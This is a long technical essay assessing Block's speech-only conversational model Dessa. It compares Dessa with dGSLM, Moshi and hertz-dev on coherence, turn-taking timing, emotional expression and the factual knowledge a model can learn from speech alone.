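Block's clips mostly show the easier skill of giving a reply that fits what a person has just said, which doesn't require the model to keep track of much else. In one, a person can't remember the title of a film and Dessa finishes the sentence. In another, Dessa reacts to an anniversary surprise with a gasp and what sounds like tearful thanks.

The guessing game with a Block intern comes closer to a test of memory. The News International reports that Dessa twice guessed the intern's object on the first try, then kept guessing after it had won.

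If the intern gave clues, Dessa had to connect them with the right word, so the correct guesses are some evidence that it learned more than how English sounds. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the clues were and how many games were not posted.

One would expect this mistake from a model that predicts well over short stretches but has a weak grasp of the whole conversation. In a guessing game, one guess very often follows another, so predicting another guess is usually safe. To stop, the model has to give a few words, such as "you won", more weight than the pattern of the preceding minute, which a four-year-old who has just won a game rarely fails to do.

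But the mistake may have a more ordinary explanation. Dessa may have misheard, may have started its next guess before the intern finished speaking, as people sometimes do, or may have taken her words as the start of another round. We can't tell which from one mistake. Qué!'s *Dessa Block IA* (2026) reports that the model also mixes up names in the demonstrations, which would be a second sign of trouble keeping track of a conversation, though people mix up names too.

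Even so, Dessa seems to talk better than the published research would lead one to expect of a model trained without text. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

Block may have found a better method. Block says it did ("we figured it out"), and Ramapuram and colleagues named a new representation or method as one of the few ways forward. Two of the main differences between Apple's largest model and its smaller ones are its longer context and richer input, and another lab could also improve on these. But Block has published nothing about its method, so the only evidence for a better one is the clips it is supposed to explain.

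Croucher calls the demonstrations hand-picked, and careful selection could hide most of the drift. The guessing game suggests that the team left some mistakes in, which is slight evidence that the typical conversation is not far worse than the clips.

Short exchanges also make coherence easier. Apple's large model had to produce a full minute of talk, about 180 words, without help. In a conversation, the other person supplies half of the content and steers the subject back. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of becoming incoherent in each sentence (an invented figure). Alone, it would stay coherent for ten sentences about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If a person steered it back after every sentence, the same model would make sense in nine replies out of ten, and listeners would think it was a very different model.

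Conversational data might help because people use fewer different words when they chat than when they write, and they repeat what the other person has said. They also fill many turns with phrases like "yeah" and "oh my god", which carry little content, so a model mainly has to produce them at the right moment. But Apple used conversational data too, so that alone can't explain why Dessa seems more coherent. Recordings with each speaker on a separate track, if Block had them, could matter more, because a model can learn from them who is answering whom.

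Block could easily produce the missing evidence. It could publish a few dozen unselected ten-minute conversations and have strangers mark where the replies stop making sense. It could also run the test that Chou and colleagues used, with three-second prompts and transcribed continuations. A perplexity near 50 would show that Dessa matches a small speech-text model over a sentence or two. The long conversations would show whether Dessa can stay coherent for longer, which Apple's model couldn't do.

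### The comparison with babies

Block's comparison of Dessa with a baby is a good argument that speech contains enough information to learn a language from. Children learn to talk before they learn to read, and adults who never learn to read can still talk.

Dessa compares much less favorably with children on the amount of speech it needed, and the gap widens if we count words heard instead of waking hours. In a 2017 study, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues had children wear small recorders all day and found that adults spoke an average of about 12,300 words a day near the child. That comes to about 18 million words in four years, or about 1,700 hours of continuous speech at three words a second. Estimates vary several-fold between families, and between studies that count all speech and those that count only speech addressed to the child.

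| Learner | Words heard | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|
| Child of four | 18 million | 1 |
| Dessa, lowest estimate | 12.5 billion | About 700 times |
| Dessa, highest estimate | 270 billion | 15,000 times |

When trained on about as much speech as a child hears, speech-only models have learned some words but very little grammar. The version of TWIST that started from random weights and was trained on 1,500 hours, close to the child's 1,700, scored 75.4% on the word test but 53.0% on the grammar test, barely better than guessing. Its recordings were also mostly clear, while a child has to learn from people who mumble and talk over each other with a television on in the background.

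Marvin Lavechin and colleagues took up this problem in 2023 with BabySLM, a set of tests that use only words and sentences a young child is likely to know. They found that models did much worse with speech than with text, and much worse with everyday recordings than with clean ones. Because the tests avoid rare words, adult vocabulary can't explain the poor results.

When Ramapuram and colleagues put today's speech-only models at the level of a three- or four-year-old, they mean scores on tests of words, grammar and short stories, not ability to learn. A child reaches that level after hearing far less speech and can also hold a conversation.

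Babies, however, do much more than listen. They see the dog when somebody says "dog", and they can point at it, ask for it and watch what happens. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed in 2024 how much sight can add. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, paired with what people were saying at the time. It learned to match many everyday words to pictures, choosing the right one of four about 62% of the time. But the network received the speech as written transcripts, so it never had to find the words in the sound.

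Blind children also learn to talk, mostly on a similar schedule, so sight can't be essential. Getting replies may matter more. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, nine-month-old American babies spent twelve short sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. The babies learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't distinguish. Other babies heard or watched recordings of the same speakers and showed no measurable learning.

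Like the babies who heard recordings, Dessa had nobody answering it, as far as Block has disclosed, although its training data contain people answering each other. A child who says "goed" may hear "Yes, she went" a second later, and one who asks for milk finds out at once whether she was understood. A model that only predicts recordings gets no such feedback on its own speech.

This objection means that Block can't cite babies as proof that listening alone is enough, because no baby learns that way. It also makes the word counts an unfair measure of Dessa's method, since a child gets help with each word and Dessa doesn't. Block lists how efficiently such models learn language as an open question, and could start to answer it by training the same design on 1,700 hours of speech and running Lavechin and colleagues' tests on the resulting model.

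## Listening, speaking and showing emotion in live conversation

Babies begin to learn when to speak long before they can say much. In a 2009 study of ten languages, Tanya Stivers and colleagues found that people take about 200 milliseconds on average to answer a yes-or-no question. Judging by experiments in which people name pictures, preparing even one word takes roughly 600 milliseconds, so a listener has to start planning a reply while the other person is still talking.

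People also often talk over each other. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) counted 6.5 overlaps a minute in English telephone calls, totalling 3.6 seconds of each minute. The silences between speakers averaged about 0.6 seconds. That average is longer than Stivers's figure partly because it leaves out overlaps, while Stivers and colleagues counted an early answer as a negative delay.

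When callers paused in the middle of their own turn, the pauses averaged about 0.8 seconds, longer than the silence between speakers. An assistant that waits for 0.7 seconds of silence before answering would therefore seem slow and still interrupt people who had only stopped to think.

### Two streams and a prediction at every step

A full-duplex model works on two synchronised audio streams, one for the person and one for itself, cut into slices of equal length. At every step it takes in the newest slice from each and predicts what comes next, without waiting for a silence.

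*NTPP* (2025) writes out how this differs from taking strict turns. If a is the person's stream and b the model's, a turn-taking model computes:

p(b | a) = Π p(bₜ | b₁, …, bₜ₋₁, all of a)

The sign Π means that the probabilities for all the steps are multiplied together. The model can't begin until it has "all of a", which means until the person has finished. A two-stream model needs only the past:

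p(a, b) = Π p(aₜ, bₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b₁, …, bₜ₋₁)

During training, such a model can predict both streams. In a live conversation, the program discards the prediction for the person's stream and uses what the microphone picked up.

Silence is one of the things the model predicts. With slices of 80 milliseconds, the length that Kyutai's codec Mimi uses, two seconds of conversation take 25 steps:

| Time | Steps | Person's stream | Model's stream |
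|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–1.20 s | 1–15 | "I missed the train" | Near-silence |
| 1.20–1.36 s | 16–17 | A short pause | Near-silence |
| 1.36–1.76 s | 18–22 | "so I" | "oh no" |
| 1.76–2.00 s | 23–25 | "had to" | Near-silence |

Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of starting to speak at each step while the person is mid-sentence (the probabilities here are invented). Over 15 steps, the chance that it interrupts is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7%. The falling pitch on "train" and the pause after it then raise the chance to 20% a step, so the chance that the model speaks within the next five steps, or 0.4 seconds, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

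"Oh no" could be a backchannel or the start of a longer reply, and the model doesn't have to choose in advance. While it is producing those words, the person says "so I", and listeners in recorded conversations usually stop when they hear that. If the person had stayed quiet, the model would have been more likely to continue with "what did you do?" than to stop talking.

The recording shows what a real listener did at each step, and the usual penalty pushes the model's probabilities towards that, so nobody has to write rules for when to speak. But small errors matter, because the model makes 750 such predictions a minute. Even a 2% chance of speaking at each step would make it interrupt after four seconds on average.

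### dGSLM learns timing but not meaning

Meta's dGSLM was the first speech-only model to generate both sides of a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each caller on a separate track.

The researchers trained a new HuBERT encoder on the calls because audiobooks contain little laughter and few sounds like "hmm". They also used 500 speech units to leave room for these sounds. On the ABX test across different speakers, the new encoder confused 8.4% of sounds from the calls, compared with 12.6% for the audiobook encoder. On audiobooks, it confused 14.7%, compared with 4.7% for the audiobook encoder, so an encoder trained on one kind of speech can do poorly on another.

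The language model consists of two copies of one small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one copy for each caller. The copies share the same weights, so the model processes both callers' speech in the same way. In the top four of its six layers, each copy can also use what the other has computed, so one caller's speech can influence the other's.

HuBERT produces 50 units a second, and most of them repeat the one before. A version of dGSLM that learned to predict every unit got 72% of them right, but only 36% of those where the sound changed. It had mostly learned to predict more of the same, and it talked slowly, with long silences. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained the model only on the changes, and had it predict separately how long each new unit would last:

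loss = −Σ log p(new unit) + Σ |true length − predicted length|

Accuracy on the changes rose to 54%, and the predicted lengths were off by about 25 milliseconds on average.

To test the timing, the researchers gave the model the first 30 seconds of 117 calls and had it continue both sides for 90 seconds. They compared the results with the real calls and with a cascade that spoke in two synthetic voices. Listeners rated shorter continuations on a scale of 1 to 5.

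| Measure | Real calls | dGSLM | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between speakers, per minute | 7.5 (4.4 s) | 7.2 (2.9 s) | 14.9 (5.3 s) |
| Pauses within a turn, per minute | 7.0 (5.5 s) | 5.4 (3.6 s) | 0 |
| Overlaps, per minute | 6.5 (3.6 s) | 10.9 (5.8 s) | 0 |
| Laughs, per minute | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Words, per minute | 181 | 212 | 217 |
| Naturalness rating | 4.23 | 3.70 | 2.38 |
| Meaningfulness rating | 4.21 | 2.48 | 2.70 |

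dGSLM changed speakers about as smoothly as people do and laughed as often. It overlapped more than the callers in the test, but they were a quiet sample, since callers in the training data overlapped 10 times a minute. It also reproduced the odd fact that pauses within a turn last longer than gaps between speakers. It did all this without any direct information about pitch, which surprised Nguyen and colleagues, because intonation is one of the cues people use to tell that a turn is ending.

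The link between the two copies mattered far more for timing than for prediction. Removing it from a simpler version of the model lowered accuracy in predicting sound changes only from 35.7% to 34.1%. But silence between speakers grew from 3.6 to 10.7 seconds a minute, and overlap from 1.7 to 6.1 seconds, because neither side could react to the other.

A benefit that small is easy to miss in training, like the benefit from a rule of grammar. Timing may be easier to learn because the same few situations keep recurring. At the rates Nguyen and colleagues measured, 2,000 hours of calls contain over two million gaps and overlaps, while any single fact and most rules of grammar would come up less often.

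The content of dGSLM's speech was poor. A text model gave transcripts of its continuations a perplexity of 606, compared with 65 for the real calls and 46 for the cascade. The listeners rated dGSLM and the cascade more closely, with a difference in meaningfulness within the margin of error, but they rated both far below the real calls. Nguyen and colleagues blamed the small speech units and limited training data.

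Later researchers tried to fix this in different ways. *Investigating the Effects of Large-Scale Pseudo-Stereo Data and Different Speech Foundation Model* (2024) describes a way to add data by splitting ordinary one-track recordings into a track for each speaker. *SLIDE* (2025) returns to using text, with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the next lines of the conversation and a version of dGSLM turning them into speech with natural timing. This approach makes sense given the results above, but the content is no longer learned from sound.

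### Moshi and the problem of separate tracks

Kyutai's Moshi brought two-stream modelling to live conversation. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) calls it the first open-source dialogue system built on a spoken language model to run in real time. Moshi is a speech-text model, so it doesn't contradict Block's claim about Dessa. Its developers had to find recordings with separated speakers, as would anyone building a speech-only model of this kind.

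Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) explain in *Moshi* that the model works with 17 items at each step: a piece of text, eight Mimi codes for Moshi's voice and eight for the user's. The program turns each item into a vector and adds the vectors to make a single input for the large network. A smaller network then predicts the 17 new items in order. Because the input is combined, the large network runs 12.5 times a second regardless of the number of streams, whereas dGSLM needs a full copy of its network for each speaker.

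At each step, Moshi first chooses the next speech sound. It produces the codes for the finer acoustic detail one or two steps later, which made the generated speech more stable. With a one-step delay, Moshi takes at least 160 milliseconds to react, because the delay adds 80 milliseconds and Mimi needs another 80 milliseconds of sound before it can produce a code. This leaves a margin of only 40 milliseconds if the aim is to match the human response time of 200 milliseconds.

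Défossez and colleagues also addressed the problem of acoustic detail swamping language. In training, an error on a first-level code, which carries the speech sounds, counts 100 times as much as an error on any other audio code, so the two first-level codes receive about 93% of the weight given to audio. The single text stream counts as much as all 16 audio codes together.

Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi to predict both sides of a conversation. Predicting the user's side lets them generate whole dialogues for testing. *NTPP* groups Moshi with models that predict only their own side, which describes how Moshi works in use but not how it was trained.

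Moshi's developers trained the model on recordings in several stages. They had 7 million hours of audio, nearly all with everyone on one track, and first trained the model on it without separating the speakers. They then used diarisation software, which marks who is speaking when. They picked one speaker at random from each recording and put that person's speech in one stream and everything else in the other.

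This gives plenty of two-stream data, but the data are unrealistic in important ways. The method can't separate the voices of two people talking at once, so the data contain no overlapping speech. The stream of a person who isn't speaking is also completely silent, while a real one contains breathing and room noise. The developers concluded that such data were far from sufficient and turned to the same 2,000 hours of telephone calls used to train dGSLM.

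Kyutai then trained Moshi on more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. Its text model generated the scripts from instructions such as "Use a lot of backchanneling", so some of what sounds spontaneous in Moshi was learned from written dialogue. A speech synthesiser, built using another 170 hours of conversation recorded on separate tracks, turned the scripts into audio.

The developers also trained Moshi to handle its own echo. A laptop's microphone picks up the model's voice from the loudspeaker, and a model without this training could treat the echo as an interruption by the user. So during training, the developers sometimes mixed a quiet copy of Moshi's voice into the user's audio stream, delayed by 100 to 500 milliseconds.

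Block's team would have faced much the same choices. If Dessa learned from millions of hours of ordinary recordings, most of them probably had both speakers on one track. Results from dGSLM and Moshi suggest that a few thousand hours of speech with each speaker on a separate track can teach a model when to talk, even if it has to learn the words from a much larger collection. The team could have started with mixed recordings and added separate tracks late in training. Standard Intelligence, a small American company, took a similar approach with hertz-dev, teaching it to handle two channels only after the main training.

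### Testing the timing of replies

In 2025, Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues published Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests in which recordings of one speaker are played to a full-duplex model to measure how it reacts. One test checks whether the model stays quiet while the speaker pauses to think, and another measures how quickly it replies once the speaker has finished. A third compares the timing of its backchannels with that of human listeners. In the fourth, the speaker interrupts the model, and a separate text model rates how well the full-duplex model's answer fits, from 0 to 5.

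dGSLM and Moshi both started talking in more than nine out of ten pauses, while Google's Gemini Live did so in about three out of ten. When the speaker had really finished, dGSLM and Moshi replied in roughly a third of a second, and Gemini Live took about 1.3 seconds. After an interruption, dGSLM's answers scored about 0.2, Moshi's 0.8 and Gemini Live's 3.4.

Reply speed is a poor measure by itself, because a model that talks in every silence will always reply quickly. dGSLM's results also look worse here than in its developers' own study. A model can match the number of gaps and overlaps in real calls without placing them at the right moments, and a model that generates both sides of a conversation can fit one side's turns to the other's, which a real person won't always do.

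These scores are from early 2025, more than a year before GPT-Live, so they are of little use for judging current products. Lin and colleagues have since added tests of overlapping speech and of multi-turn conversations, in which an automated examiner talks to the model. *DuplexAct-Bench* (September 2026) extends testing to models that speak on their own initiative.

Block has published no results from any of these, but some of its clips show full-duplex timing. Block says that in a conversation about the release, Dessa laughs as soon as something is funny, without waiting for the speaker to finish, which a strictly turn-taking system couldn't do. In the clip about a forgotten film, Dessa supplies the title when the other person pauses mid-sentence, a point at which a model should usually keep quiet. The timing is good only because the person wanted help, so the model had to respond to more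 than the silence.

A conversation with GPT-Live-1 tests the model differently from a conversation with a person. People adjust to an awkward partner, for instance by waiting longer or starting again when both speak at once, which can make a model's timing look better than it is. GPT-Live-1 may adjust less, or differently. But its developer also built it to handle interruptions, so if the conversation goes smoothly, it's hard to tell which model is responsible.

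Outsiders could already measure some of this, because the player on Block's page presents each clip as two synchronised speaker tracks. If they can extract those tracks, a simple voice detector would give the same kinds of measurements for Dessa that Nguyen and colleagues reported for dGSLM. If gaps and overlaps are as frequent as in real calls, one minute from each of the six clips would yield about 84 in total. That is enough for a rough comparison, though Block selected the clips.

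The two tracks don't reveal how Dessa works inside. Block could record a person and a model separately whatever the model's design.

### Laughter, loudness and stress

A speech-only model can learn laughter the same way it learns words, as long as its speech units or audio frames preserve the sound. dGSLM needed no separate component for laughing because its units covered laughter and the callers in its training data laughed about every 17 seconds. By contrast, IT之家's *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), a Chinese news article, says that speech systems such as ElevenLabs v4 and Fish Audio Drama 3 rely on tags to control emotion, and that nobody outside Block knows whether Dessa uses something similar internally.

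Loudness is easy to represent in log-mel frames, the energy measurements that Apple's models use. Doubling the height of the sound wave quadruples the energy in every frequency band, so after taking logarithms, all 80 numbers in the frame rise by log 4. A model can therefore treat louder speech as the same speech with a constant added.

This makes one of Block's examples less mysterious. Dessa gets louder when asked to speak up, and Block comments, "Nobody taught it that." But people in recorded conversations usually do speak up when they hear "sorry, can you speak up?" A model that predicts louder frames after such a request is penalized less than one that doesn't, so Dessa could have learned this from the recordings without anyone adding examples to teach it. Moshi's developers did add such examples, generating conversations in which a user asks for an angry voice or for Moshi to talk like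 a pirate. If Block gave Dessa none, the fact that it gets louder on request is a real if modest sign of learning from ordinary conversation.

The whispered "oh my god" in the anniversary clip needs more detail in the signal. When people whisper, their vocal cords don't vibrate, so the voice has no pitch, though the speech sounds are still recognisable. A model limited to GSLM's 100 or 200 units would tend to lose the whisper and gasp in its normal voice.

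To capture stress and intonation, a model needs either a detailed representation of the sound or a separate description of them. In 2021, Eugene Kharitonov and colleagues at Meta tried the second approach with a model called pGSLM, which receives and predicts a duration and a pitch along with each speech unit. The extra information improved its predictions of both the speech units and the prosody. This fits the idea that how people say something helps to predict what they say next.

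Speech models learn prosody more easily than they learn which prosody fits the words. Gallil Maimon, Amit Roth and Yossi Adi tested both abilities in 2024 with a benchmark called SALMon. Like sWUGGY, it compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two recordings. In some pairs, the voice or emotion changes abruptly halfway through one recording. In others, both recordings have the same words, but only one has a tone that suits them.

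pGSLM preferred the recording with a constant voice 83% of the time, and a large version of TWIST did so 71% of the time. When the question was whether the tone suited the words, both scored between 51% and 56%, barely above chance. People got more than 90% right. So these speech-only models had learned to keep a voice steady but had hardly any sense of which words call for a sad one.

Dessa does much better than that if its clips are typical. IT之家 describes one in which Dessa sounds tired as it talks about being worn out by work, and another in which it seems close to tears as it describes feeling reassured. SALMon would be an easy way to check whether Dessa's tone generally suits its words, as long as the model can assign probabilities to recordings.

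### Hearing how somebody feels

Block also claims that Dessa "natively hears and speaks emotion". Hearing emotion and speaking it are separate abilities. A model can sound suitably tearful without recognising that the other person is tearful, which would require it to respond differently because of how that person's voice sounds.

The clips are much better evidence for speaking than for hearing. In the anniversary clip, someone who only read the transcript would also know that the surprise called for a gasp. Block says Dessa sounds genuinely empathetic in the life advice clip, but that reader could also tell from the request for advice that sympathy was in order. A cascade with a good text model and an expressive synthesiser could react in much the same way, though with a longer delay.

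Block's test sentence, "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code", would separate the two abilities, because only the stress changes from one version to the next. None of Block's captions describes such a test. Testing for emotion would require sentences like "I'm fine, thanks", which a person can say cheerfully or through tears. A tester could record 100 of these, choose one of the two tones for each at random, play them to Dessa and keep only its replies. Strangers would then guess from each reply which tone had prompted it. If Dessa ignored tone, they would be right about half the time, and they would get 59 or more right by luck less than 5% of the time.

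The result matters for Block's argument that Dessa is a step towards safer AI. Block asks readers to imagine being in serious pain while a voice assistant "has no idea and just keeps going". An assistant that sounds caring but can't hear pain might be worse than one with a flat voice, because people would expect it to notice.

A speech-only model could learn to detect pain in the same way as stress, because a cracking voice changes what the other person says next, but only if the recordings contain enough such moments. Telephone calls between strangers on a set topic, like those used to train dGSLM, probably include very few people in serious pain. Block hasn't described the conversations it used to train Dessa, so it is unclear how often they included distress, or whether the people who replied handled it well.

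### Was Dessa the first?

Block's claim to be first has several conditions. The model must have learned only from human speech, a person must be able to talk to it live, and the conversation must be realistic. Earlier models come close in different ways:

| Model | Text in training | Live conversation with a person | Evidence of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM (2022) | Transcripts only helped to locate speech | No | Good timing, poor meaning |
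| Moshi (2024) | Yes | Yes | Several-minute conversations |
| hertz-dev, two-channel version (2024) | Very probably a text model's weights | Yes, experimental | Samples only |
| hertz-dev, audio-only version (2024) | No text model's weights | No | Samples only |
| Dessa (2026) | None, according to Block | Yes | Selected clips |

dGSLM satisfies the condition on training almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues used the calls' transcripts to find the stretches with speech in them when they trained the encoder and the synthesiser, but the model never received the words. It fails on live conversation. HuBERT looks at the sound both before and after each slice, so it can't encode speech as it arrives, and the researchers tested dGSLM by having it play both parts.

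hertz-dev is a more serious rival. Standard Intelligence, which then had a team of four in San Francisco, released the model's weights in November 2024. It has 8.5 billion parameters and learned from 20 million hours of audio, according to *hertz dev*. It handles two channels, and people can talk to it through a microphone. On a single high-end gaming graphics card, it responds in about 120 milliseconds, faster than people usually do.

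The main version of hertz-dev drew on text as well as speech, because it started partly from the weights of a text model trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Introducing hertz-dev* also describes a version that Standard Intelligence published without those weights. Both versions were trained on 500 billion audio tokens, or about 17 million hours at eight tokens a second, which is towards the upper end of the estimated range for Dessa.

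So an audio-only hertz-dev was publicly available almost two years before Dessa. It isn't quite a counterexample, because the released code can load the audio-only weights only in one-channel mode, in which the model continues a single recording. Live conversation needs two-channel mode, for which the code always loads a different set of files, very probably derived from the main version with its text-model weights. Anyone with the skill and hardware could have trained the audio-only version further for two channels, but there seems to be no public record of anyone doing so.

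Even the audio-only version might not meet Block's standard of "no text". Its developers don't say how they got phonetics into its 15-bit codes, and if they used phonetic labels, it relied on a small amount of writing.

There is also no good evidence that hertz-dev could hold a realistic conversation. Standard Intelligence calls it a base model, meaning it was not trained to act like an assistant or a good conversation partner. Its published samples include nine seconds of prompt, and the company reported no listening tests. The company said it was already training a larger version to improve "the raw capabilities and final coherence of the model", which suggests that coherence was a weakness.

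If Block's account of the training is accurate, its claim is probably true as worded, because no earlier model is known to have combined training on speech alone with live conversation of this quality. Each part had a precedent, though, and the step from hertz-dev's audio-only version to Dessa looks more like a large gain in quality than the new category of model that Block describes.

Block doesn't define "realistic". If the word refers to timing and tone, dGSLM's calls were already fairly realistic in 2022, when listeners rated their naturalness at 3.70, compared with 4.23 for real calls. If it also means that the conversation makes sense, dGSLM clearly fails. Dessa has no rating, but Block could get one by repeating Nguyen and colleagues' listening test. Anyone can run the same test on hertz-dev, because its weights are free to download.

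## What facts a model can learn from speech alone

People can talk for a while without knowing much, but eventually someone asks a factual question, such as who was in a film. Commercial systems can pass such a question to a text model. Dessa has no text model, so it can only use what people happened to say in its training recordings.

### How a fact gets into the weights

A model learns a fact when the fact makes some later sound easier to predict. Suppose somebody in a recording says "that shark film, what's it called, *Jaws*". A model that hasn't linked sharks with the title might give *Jaws* a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a penalty of 13.3 bits, while one that has might give it 1 in 2, for a penalty of 1 bit (both probabilities are invented). The link saves 12.3 bits, much more than the 0.85 bits saved by a correct verb form in the earlier example, but only when somebody brings up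 the film.

A rough count shows how often that might happen in 10 million hours of speech. If conversations last half an hour, about the average length of the recordings Apple collected, there are 20 million of them. The other assumptions in this table are guesses:

| | *Jaws* is the film about a shark | The Treaty of Nerchinsk dates from 1689 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that mention the subject | 1 in 2,000, or 10,000 | 1 in 10 million, or 2 |
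| Share of those in which somebody states the fact | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Times somebody states the fact | 2,000 | 0.4 |

An average of 0.4 means that the recordings probably never mention the date, since the chance of that is e^−0.4, or 67%. At 1.2 million hours, the lowest estimate for Dessa, the shark comes up 240 times and the treaty's date almost certainly never does. Any of the guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten, and one history podcast could mention the date several times. But the gap between the two facts is so large that it would remain after most such corrections.

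Even for the famous film, learning the fact saves only about 25,000 bits, at 12.3 bits for each of 2,000 mentions. If a choice between verb forms comes up once in every 100 words, the verb rule saves about 900 million bits over the same recordings, or 37,000 times as much. We should therefore expect a speech-only model to sound grammatical long before it learns many facts.

Research on text models gives some idea of how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents contained the information needed to answer each question in a trivia set. A model with 176 billion parameters correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents, and over 55% of those with around 10,000. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about rarely mentioned subjects, adds that models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular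 ones. If a model's training speech mentions *Jaws* 2,000 times and a lesser-known shark film twice, the model will probably answer "*Jaws*" to questions about either.

Dessa's factual knowledge is much more likely to be limited by a shortage of well-repeated facts in its recordings than by its size. Using invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that a text model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about half that if each appears 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. A speech model needs much of this capacity for voices and sounds, but a tenth of it would still hold tens of millions of simple facts.

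### Why conversation contains few facts

By Block's comparison, a large text model learns from hundreds of times more words than Dessa did. If people stated a fact as often in speech as in writing, it would have appeared hundreds of times less often in Dessa's training data than in the text model's.

People state facts less often in speech than in writing. Two friends who have seen *Jaws* talk about "the bit on the boat" without mentioning the director or the year. An encyclopaedia article starts with the title, the year and the director because its writer can't assume the reader knows them. Some kinds of writing also have almost no spoken counterpart. Hardly anybody reads computer code aloud, and spoken mathematics is ambiguous. For example, "x squared over two plus one" could mean x²/2 + 1 or x²/(2 + 1).

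Names are also harder to recognize in speech than in text. "Nguyen" is always written with the same six letters, but English speakers say something like "win", "nwin" or "noo-yen". Until the model learns that these are the same name, what it learns from one pronunciation doesn't help with the others, so it may learn no more from 30 mentions than it would from ten in text. Some names also sound like other words, such as "Wales" and "whales", and the model has to tell them apart by context.

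Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that extracting general knowledge from speech takes a lot of computing, but they were explaining other people's results and didn't test any model on facts.

### Moshi's answers to spoken questions

The most useful direct measurement is still from *Moshi* (2024), in which Kyutai's researchers asked several models spoken questions from three collections and counted the correct answers. Web Questions contains questions people typed into Google, a text model wrote Llama Questions, and quiz enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA.

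| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 1.5% | 4.0% | Not reported |
| AudioLM | 2.3% | 7.0% | Not reported |
| TWIST, 7 billion parameters | 1.1% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Moshi without its inner monologue | 9.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Moshi | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |
| Helium, Moshi's text model, with written questions | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |

The inner monologue roughly tripled Moshi's score on all three sets. The two versions differ mainly in whether the model writes its words as it speaks them, so this is good evidence that producing text helps a voice model answer questions. It may help more with recalling facts than with storing them, because both versions very probably started from Helium's weights and so began with the same knowledge.

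For the same reason, the scores without the inner monologue don't show what a model can learn from sound alone. Many of Moshi's synthetic training conversations also drew on paragraphs of Wikipedia. The researchers added trivia questions with answers, and simple sums, after noticing that Moshi did badly on such tasks. A model without written output could still learn those facts from the audio, but they originally came from text.

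The scores at the top of the table, by contrast, may be too low. GSLM and AudioLM learned from a small fraction of the speech that Dessa probably had, and they were not post-trained to answer questions instead of continuing them. TWIST did worst on two sets even though it started from a text model, so inheriting a text model's weights is not enough by itself.

Moshi's loss of knowledge relative to Helium was greatest on TriviaQA. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the style of the questions, which can run to several sentences, whereas Moshi was trained on short, conversational ones. Normally, half the batches in Moshi's main audio training were text-only. When the researchers trained a version without these batches, its TriviaQA score fell from 22.8% to 18.3%, so a model can lose facts it already has while it learns to speak.

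Kyutai trained a model much more like Dessa, a version of Moshi that started from random weights and learned from audio alone, with no inner monologue. It scored 74.8% on the word test, 59.9% on grammar and 56.9% on story endings, compared with 74.3%, 58.9% and 58.7% for the same model started from Helium. Helium's weights no longer helped with words and grammar, which supports Block's claim that a model can do without them. They still helped slightly with the stories, which require some common sense. The paper gives no question-answering scores for the version that started from random weights.

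### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have done little to fill this gap, because researchers have had hardly any large text-free models to test. According to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), nearly every modern speech model trained on millions of hours of audio either starts from a text model or includes text in its training.

*S3-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants on scientific terms and abbreviations, finds that how much a voice model knows depends largely on its underlying text model. Nearly all the voice models scored lower than the text models inside them, most by more than five percentage points. These results don't show how many scientific terms a model could learn by listening.

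Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, examined how speech-text models retrieve facts. They played the models 282 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and calculated at each layer which written words the model would have output if that layer had been the last. In the middle layers of their best model, the word being spoken was among the ten most likely written words 62% of the time, though nobody had trained the model to transcribe. The correct answer to the prompt was also among the top ten 42% of the time, before it was spoken.

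This happened only in models that had both started from a text model and trained on sequences that switch between speech and writing. Across all the models, those with clearer hidden transcription more often preferred "The color of a banana is yellow" to the same sentence with "red". Sternberg and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Still, it fits the result for Moshi's inner monologue, since in both cases a speech model seems to reach its facts through written words.

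A model like Dessa has no written words to use as an intermediate step, so it would have to connect the sound of "France" directly to the sound of "Paris". These results don't rule that out. The models that started from random weights did badly on the facts, but each model in that comparison trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens. Even if all of those tokens were speech, at six per word they would amount to about 20,000 hours, roughly 1/500 of a mid-range estimate for Dessa.

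### Distilling a text model into a speech model

In October 2026, Chou and colleagues tried to transfer a text model's knowledge to a model that takes in speech and replies in speech. Using a teacher lowered the perplexity of the model's speech, and the same method had a larger effect on its factual knowledge.

They started with Alibaba's Qwen3 and kept an unchanged copy of it as the teacher. For each training recording, a program picks a random boundary between two words. The student model hears everything before the boundary as sound only. After it, the student has to write the next word, speak it, write the one after that, and so on. The teacher makes its own predictions from a correct transcript. The student's penalty has three parts:

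penalty = (1 − λ) × error on the written word + λ × difference from the teacher + error on the sound

The setting λ controls how much weight the teacher gets. One in five training batches was ordinary web text, so that Qwen3 would lose its existing knowledge more slowly.

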